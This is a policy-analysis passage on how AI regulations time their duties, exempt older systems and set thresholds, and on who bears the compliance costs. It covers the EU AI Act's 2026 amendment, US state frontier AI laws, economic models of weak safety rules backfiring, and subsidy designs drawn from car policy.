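*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. For high-risk systems with certain uses, such as sorting job applications, it moved the start of the main duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

The amendment also changed which systems are exempt. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together. The act originally exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026, unless their designs changed significantly after that date. The cutoff is now the day the duties start, so a hiring tool launched in the 16 months between the old and new cutoffs no longer has to comply.

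The exemption covers every copy of a system if the company lawfully sold or put into use at least one copy before the cutoff. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could sell the same version to new customers in 2035 without the conformity assessment that a new system would need. Trucking companies, by contrast, had to buy each exempt truck before the deadline.

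The exemption has no end date for most high-risk systems. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Components of the EU's large border and police databases that were in use before August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030.

Other parts of the act give existing products less time:

- **General-purpose models:** Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Most hosted models of that age will probably be gone by then.
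- **Marking AI-generated content:** Providers of systems already on the market in August 2026 had four months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output.
- **Intimate images:** The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images also took effect on December 2, 2026, and it covers old systems as well as new ones.

An exemption for existing high-risk systems will last longest when the software doesn't depend on a model hosted by another company. If a hiring tool runs on a hosted model and the model's developer shuts it down, the tool's maker has to replace the model, which would probably count as a significant change and end the exemption. A tool built on an open-weight model can stay the same indefinitely.

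### Start dates in American laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. From January 1, 2028, it must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before it needs an auditor. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to fit the new requirements into their existing compliance work for California and New York. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

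In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before the Illinois requirement. Few experienced auditors are available, so a rush to hire them could raise their prices.

Under the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. Most hosted models on sale when the law passed would be gone before those measures began.

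In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Computing used for later changes also counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so updating a model just below the threshold could bring it under the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a similar trigger for reports in a federal draft, the Great American AI Act.

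These clauses differ in how strongly they reward a company for leaving an old system unchanged.

| Clause | Treatment of older AI | Reward for keeping it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Exempt until the design changes significantly | Strong, and permanent for most private uses |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Two extra years for models released before August 2025 | Small and temporary |
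| EU ban on non-consensual intimate images | No exemption | None |
| Illinois transparency report | No new report without a substantial change | Small, since large developers already publish similar documents |
| Illinois framework and audit | Cover old and new frontier models | None |

### Updating and retiring old AI models

The clearest way to limit an exemption is to set a date when it ends, as the EU did for public authorities. An end date of two years would affect few hosted models, because most are retired sooner. It would matter more for specialized software that a company might otherwise sell unchanged for a decade. Small customers could face the whole cost at once, and some could leave. Giving them notice and letting them move to any compliant product would reduce that risk.

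Lawmakers could also require providers to add safeguards to old hosted models. One of Stavins's reasons for exempting old factories was that upgrading them is expensive. That reason applies much less to a filter that runs alongside a hosted model, because the provider can add it for all users at once, but it still applies to records about the training data, which may be impossible to reconstruct if nobody kept them. A sensible rule could therefore require filters on old models but exempt those models from some of the paperwork.

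The law would also have to make clear that a safety fix doesn't end an exemption. Otherwise a provider might delay a useful repair, as the power companies seem to have delayed upgrades. Fixing a security hole probably wouldn't count as a significant design change under the EU AI Act, but a small company that isn't sure might leave its software alone.

A third option is for providers to move users to a newer, compliant model by default. Most chatbot users would notice little, but businesses that buy access by the token may have to adapt their software and pay more. If the law required providers to keep the old price for a year, fewer small firms would leave, though providers might charge more for new models at launch to compensate.

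Moving users automatically also assumes that the new model is safer. A deadline that forced customers onto a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on safety grounds, would have made them less safe. The provider should therefore have to test the replacement before switching users to it.

### Copies that nobody can update

None of these measures affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer does not control them and may not know who has them. The EU's amendment on intimate images accounts for this. Under it, providers that control their systems, for instance through a website, are expected to follow up reports of misuse, and corrections must be reasonable given how the system was released, including as open source.

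The car policies don't transfer to AI models either. States can charge a fee on an old car because they have a record of it, but nobody registers copies of a model. A government could pay people to delete their copies, but anyone could make another copy first.

A law could require companies that host open-weight models for others to filter an old model's answers or stop offering it after a certain date, which would protect a shopkeeper who uses the model through an app. The hosted version would then cost slightly more, but probably few poorer users would switch to running their own copy, because a leading open-weight model needs hardware that costs far more than a chatbot subscription. They could more realistically switch to smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop, which developers keep making more capable.

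## Who must comply and who pays

Lawmakers also choose which companies a rule covers, which determines whose users get a safeguard and whose prices rise. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Many AI products involve two companies, one that develops a general model and one that builds an app on it, so a rule can bind either or both.

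### Thresholds and exemptions

Most of the heavier duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies that exceed both a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. The EU AI Act relies mainly on computing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and so needs the strictest treatment, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

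A revenue threshold makes sense for costs that are the same for every company. A $5 million audit would take at most 1 percent of a covered company's revenue, but half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. The threshold still covers the companies that run the most popular free chatbots, such as OpenAI and Google, so it probably leaves out few of the people who use AI for free.

It suits open-weight models less well. A company that gives its model away can have many users but little revenue, and those users may have the weakest safeguards.

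A computing threshold can miss small models, which companies can train with far less computing than their flagships. Free users often get these small models, which may also refuse less, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the biology test. A law that applied the threshold to each model separately could require safeguards on the flagship but not on the small model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor rules that apply to a company as a whole, which would avoid this.

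Some laws also excuse small businesses that use AI from some requirements. Colorado's SB 205, as legislators passed it in 2024, let firms with fewer than 50 employees skip the impact assessment if they used the system as its developer intended and didn't train it on their own data. Ball's fictional dentist would probably have qualified. The EU AI Act gives small companies simpler forms and lower assessment fees, but their high-risk systems must meet the same safety requirements. The Act also excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation, unless the models are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

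### What an exemption does to users

A small company that is exempt from a rule can keep its price down, but its users go without the safeguard. In the break-even example, the harm is 10 from the company's product without the safeguard, 7 with it, and 20 from the unregulated product. Covering the company then reduces harm if fewer than 23 percent of its users leave for the unregulated product.

The answer changes if some of them move to another compliant product. Suppose the cost of complying forces the company to close, and a share y of its users go to a regulated rival while the rest go to an unregulated product. Their average harm is

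7y + 20(1 − y),

which is below 10 if y is more than 10/13, or 77 percent. So a rule that closes a small provider can still leave its users safer on average, as long as about four in five find a compliant replacement. That is plausible for a general chatbot, because large companies offer free ones. It is less plausible for a specialized tool with no regulated competitor.

An exempt product can also attract users from regulated ones. If it is as safe as the regulated products were before the rule, users who switch are no worse off than before, so the exemption reduces the rule's benefit without making the rule harmful. The rule can harm users if they switch to exempt products that were less safe to begin with, such as an open-weight model that attackers can easily hijack.

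Lawmakers could exempt small companies from requirements with fixed costs, such as paperwork, but still require filters, whose cost grows with use. A small company could probably afford a filter if it didn't have to develop one itself.

### How a weak rule for app makers can backfire

Exempting the developer of an AI model while regulating the company that builds on it can make the product less safe even if no user leaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed this with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In their model, one company, the generalist, develops a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes.

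The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies agree how to split the revenue either before this announcement or just after it. The generalist then develops the model to some level of safety, and the specialist either improves it further or gives up. Finally, the companies sell the product and split the revenue as agreed.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. If the generalist reaches level g, the specialist raises it to s, and they split the revenue equally, their profits are

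generalist: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)².

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. The generalist can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 to sell anything. The generalist collects half of the 0.4 in revenue at no cost, so its profit rises to 0.2. The specialist pays 0.16 to do all the safety work and keeps 0.04. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

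| Minimum required | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues worked out the cases with no minimum and with both. The other rows follow from their formulas.

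With both minimums, the product is twice as safe and each company earns a third more than with no rule. Promises alone couldn't have achieved this. If the generalist had voluntarily gone to 0.5, the specialist would have added only 0.25 and earned 0.31, leaving the generalist with 0.13. The generalist would expect this and do less. A rule that binds both companies keeps either from doing less than its minimum.

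A strict minimum standard that applies only to the specialist achieves the same level of safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. If the specialist is a small firm with a cheap app, this is a problem for poorer users because any further cost would put the firm out of business.

The range of rules that backfire is fairly narrow. If revenue is split equally, a minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because the generalist would earn only 0.15 by doing no safety work. Minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire, and higher ones raise safety. If the generalist gets only a fifth of the revenue, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5. Gizmodo's headline on the study, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), is therefore broader than the result.

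The effect does not depend on one set of numbers, though. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for costs of this form, some weak minimum backfires under any revenue split that doesn't give everything to one company. They also computed the outcomes of 105,651 combinations of minimums in a version where the companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired there too.

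In that version, if safety work makes performance work cheaper, suitable minimums for both companies raise both safety and performance. If the costs are independent, safety rises and performance stays the same. If safety work makes performance work more expensive, performance falls.

Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate model developers, and in the model a minimum for the generalist alone never backfires. The EU AI Act covers both kinds of company. The rule to avoid is one that applies only to apps and requires no more than their makers already achieve. It would raise h1 above h0, so it would do net harm even with no displacement. Lawmakers might be drawn to it because it seems cheap and uncontroversial.

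### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives wrong advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety work to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

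In this model, each agency has a target for total safety and does whatever the provider leaves undone. Suppose the target is 100 and the provider supplies 40, so each agency adds 60. A rule requiring the agencies to reach 80 changes nothing, but one requiring 120 makes them do more, and the provider does at least as much as before.

A minimum for the provider alone also never reduces total safety. If the minimum required the provider to supply 70, each agency would add 30 instead of 60, and the total would stay at 100. Safety work would move from many small agencies to one large provider, which could lower the cost of cheap apps without making them safer.

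Tsoy's result differs from Laufer and colleagues', which Tsoy attributes to their cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain alone may explain the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist agrees on a share of the revenue before doing any work, so it can leave the specialist with higher costs and still collect the same share. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its work, so an agency left with more work to do will pay less.

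Even with Laufer and colleagues' cost formula, a safety minimum for the specialist doesn't backfire if the companies wait until the generalist finishes its work, then agree on a fixed fee that splits the remaining gain equally. The minimum makes the generalist's safety work more valuable, because the specialist has to pay for every step the generalist skips. The generalist therefore never does less safety work than it would without the rule, unless the minimum is so strict that the product isn't worth selling.

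Most small firms buy access to a model after its developer has finished it, at a published price, and can switch to another. The timing in Tsoy's model fits these firms better, although they rarely get to negotiate. A long partnership with a fixed revenue split is closer to the other economic model. But a developer that neglects safety loses income only if its customers notice. A small firm may find AI models as hard to judge as drivers find automatic brakes, so public test results would help.

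In Tsoy's model, very strict rules can lead the agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that the agencies are alike and that the regulator enforces the rules perfectly. Neither model includes users who switch to an unregulated open-weight model because of a rule. Both models are useful for predicting how safe the regulated product will be, but not how many people will keep using it.

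### Sharing the cost of testing

Suppose 100 small firms build apps on the same model, and each spends $20,000 checking it for the same weaknesses, for a total of $2 million. If they split the cost of one thorough $200,000 test instead, each would pay $2,000, or nothing if a government paid. Each firm would still have to test its own app, since a general test of the model can't cover everything a clinic or a law office might do with it.

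Governments already pay for some testing of this kind, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the Singapore-led tests in ten languages, and small companies can use the results for free. The results matter most for the weaknesses these companies are least able to find themselves. Laufer notes, for example, that a company building medical software can't easily identify faults it inherits from the underlying model.

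Public funding for testing wouldn't lower prices much, since testing is a one-off cost. It could keep a small product on sale that would otherwise be withdrawn, and it could shorten delays before release. But developers might do less testing themselves, as the generalist in Laufer and colleagues' model does less when someone else must finish the work. Governments could avoid this by requiring developers to run their own tests and using publicly funded tests as a check.

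A government could also subsidize safety work directly. Tsoy finds that the subsidy should go to whichever company's work determines the final level of safety. If the agencies add their own safeguards, subsidizing them raises total safety, while subsidizing the provider mostly replaces work the agencies would have done. If the provider already does all the safety work, it should get the subsidy.

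The case for subsidizing the provider is that its work benefits every agency. The agencies might gain by jointly paying for a safer model, but each one negotiates alone, so the provider doesn't receive the full value of its work. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

Companies sometimes share safety technology without a subsidy. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Volvo opened its three-point seat belt to other carmakers in 1959. Three years earlier, Ford had marketed seat belts for an extra $9 without gaining an advantage over its competitors. Free access to a design can make a safety rule much cheaper to meet, since rivals don't have to invent their own. Anthropic has described its cheaper filter in a paper, but a small developer would still have to build and train its own version. If large developers released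 working filters, a requirement to use one would cost small companies much less.

### Capping the cost of compliance

The researchers who criticized the 2018 plan to freeze US fuel-economy standards proposed a safety valve instead, which would let carmakers that found the standards too expensive buy credits from the government at a fixed price. No company would then spend more than that price on an improvement, and the standards could keep rising for those that found cheaper ways to meet them. Programs that cap pollution and let companies trade permits often have a similar arrangement.

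This works less well for AI. A gallon of gasoline does the same climate damage whichever car burns it, so it doesn't matter much which carmaker improves its cars. But a person whose AI provider pays a fee instead of installing a filter gets no protection from a filter on someone else's chatbot.

Suppose a new filter, like Anthropic's 2025 filters in the phase-in example, would raise prices by 23.7 percent and displace about 17.5 percent of users. A 5 percent cap would lower that displacement to about 4 percent. The table assumes that fee revenue doesn't improve safety, and that a filter built within the cap reduces harm by half as much as the full filter.

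| Rule | Users displaced | Harm to those who stay | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Full filter | 17.5% | 7 | 9.3 |
| Provider pays the capped fee and installs no filter | 4% | 10 | 10.4 |
| Provider installs the best filter the cap pays for | 4% | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Paying the fee is worse than having no rule, because it drives some people away and protects nobody. It is better than the full filter only if the filter would displace more than about 26 percent of users. The partial filter does best here, although that depends on how much protection the capped spending provides. Anthropic's later design, which costs far less to run, suggests that this could be a lot.

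A cap suits safeguards that protect the user, such as checks on medical advice, but it is a poor choice for filters against weapons or cyberattacks, because criminals would look for the provider with the weakest filters. The regulator would also need to verify what a filter costs, which providers would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Subsidies for poorer buyers

France has tried several ways of making cleaner cars affordable, including a tax on new cars with high emissions and a subsidy for those with low ones, both in place since 2008. *Greening the car fleet* (Bousquet, 2025) reports that only a quarter of French car sales are of new cars, and that companies buy more than half of those. Households, especially poorer ones, mostly buy used cars. In the poorest tenth of districts, three-quarters of the cars people bought were more than seven years old, while in the richest tenth, three-quarters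 were less than five years old.

Bousquet combined registration records for 2016 to 2019 with prices from a popular used-car website, covering about three-quarters of the cars that households bought in mainland France. The estimates confirm that buyers with lower incomes respond more to price, though the difference is modest. Buyers in an area with a median income of €30,000 were about 12 percent less sensitive to price than those in an area with €20,000. Studies of new cars alone had found a weak effect of income on price sensitivity, or even the opposite effect, probably because those data include few poorer people.

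Bousquet then simulated two subsidies that France introduced later, along with the arrival of a cheap electric car.

| Policy | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used electric cars, 2021 to early 2024 | €1,000 for a car at least two years old | Poor rural households gained most |
| New electric cars, 2023 | €7,000 for households below the median income, €5,000 above it | Poorer households gained little, and middle-income ones lost out |
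| A small, cheap new electric car | Modeled on the Dacia Spring, which cost €18,400 in 2021 | Poor rural households gained most, and total gains were larger than from the used-car subsidy |

The results of the 2023 subsidy support the simulation. Only 15 percent of the households that received it had incomes below the median, even though these lower-income households were entitled to €2,000 more than the others. A larger subsidy doesn't help households that still can't afford the product.

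The simulated gains are less certain. Electric cars made up only 0.36 percent of the purchases in the 2019 data, partly because Bousquet had to leave out leased cars. The data also gave the typical income of an area instead of each buyer's own. And the model doesn't limit the number of used cars for sale, but a subsidy for a scarce used car can raise its price, so the seller gets part of the money.

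The French case suggests that a government that wants to help poorer AI users should subsidize the products those users already use. A discount on an expensive chatbot subscription would mostly help people who could afford one anyway. A small, inexpensive model with good safeguards could help poorer users more, as the cheap car did in the simulation.

Free users pay nothing, so a subsidy would have to go to the provider. If an age check cost $1 per user, a government could cover 10 million users for $10 million, on condition that the provider kept operating in the country and left its free usage limits unchanged. The government would have to check that the accounts belonged to real people, and the poorest countries might not have the money.

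### Comparing the designs

The table shows which step between a rule and its effect on poorer users each design acts on. It includes the designs in this section and those for timing and old products.

| Design | Link it acts on | Evidence | Main weakness | AI rule it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Cost | Calculations of cost per user | Misses free open-weight models | Safety frameworks and audits |
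| Excusing small firms from paperwork only | Cost | Calculations, but no measured results | They still need an affordable filter | Risk assessments |
| Minimums for both developer and app maker | Harm | Two mathematical models, which disagree about weak rules | No data from a real law | Rules for medical or hiring tools |
| Public or shared testing | Cost and access | Existing government tests, but no measure of savings | Developers may test less | Tests of general models |
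| Cap on compliance costs | Price | A proposal for fuel standards | Less protection for users | Expensive new filters that protect the user |
| Subsidy for products poorer people use | Price and choice | French simulation and Dutch scrapping program | Sellers may keep part of the money | Identity or age checks |
| Exemption for old products, with an end date | Choice | US exhaust standards and power plants | Users miss later improvements | Specialized software |
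| Long notice | Cost | India's airbag proposal and US truck sales | Users wait longer, and some buy early to avoid the rule | Safeguards that require a redesign |
| Rising percentages | Cost and price | US stability-control rule | Cheap products may come last | Filters that are getting cheaper |
| Paying people to switch | Choice | European and US scrapping programs | Pays many who would have switched anyway | Old specialized software in small firms |
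| Adding safeguards to old hosted models | Harm | Low cost of current filters | Can't reach downloaded copies | Filters |
| Moving users to a compliant model by default | Choice | Providers already retire old models | The new model may be less safe | Consumer chatbots |
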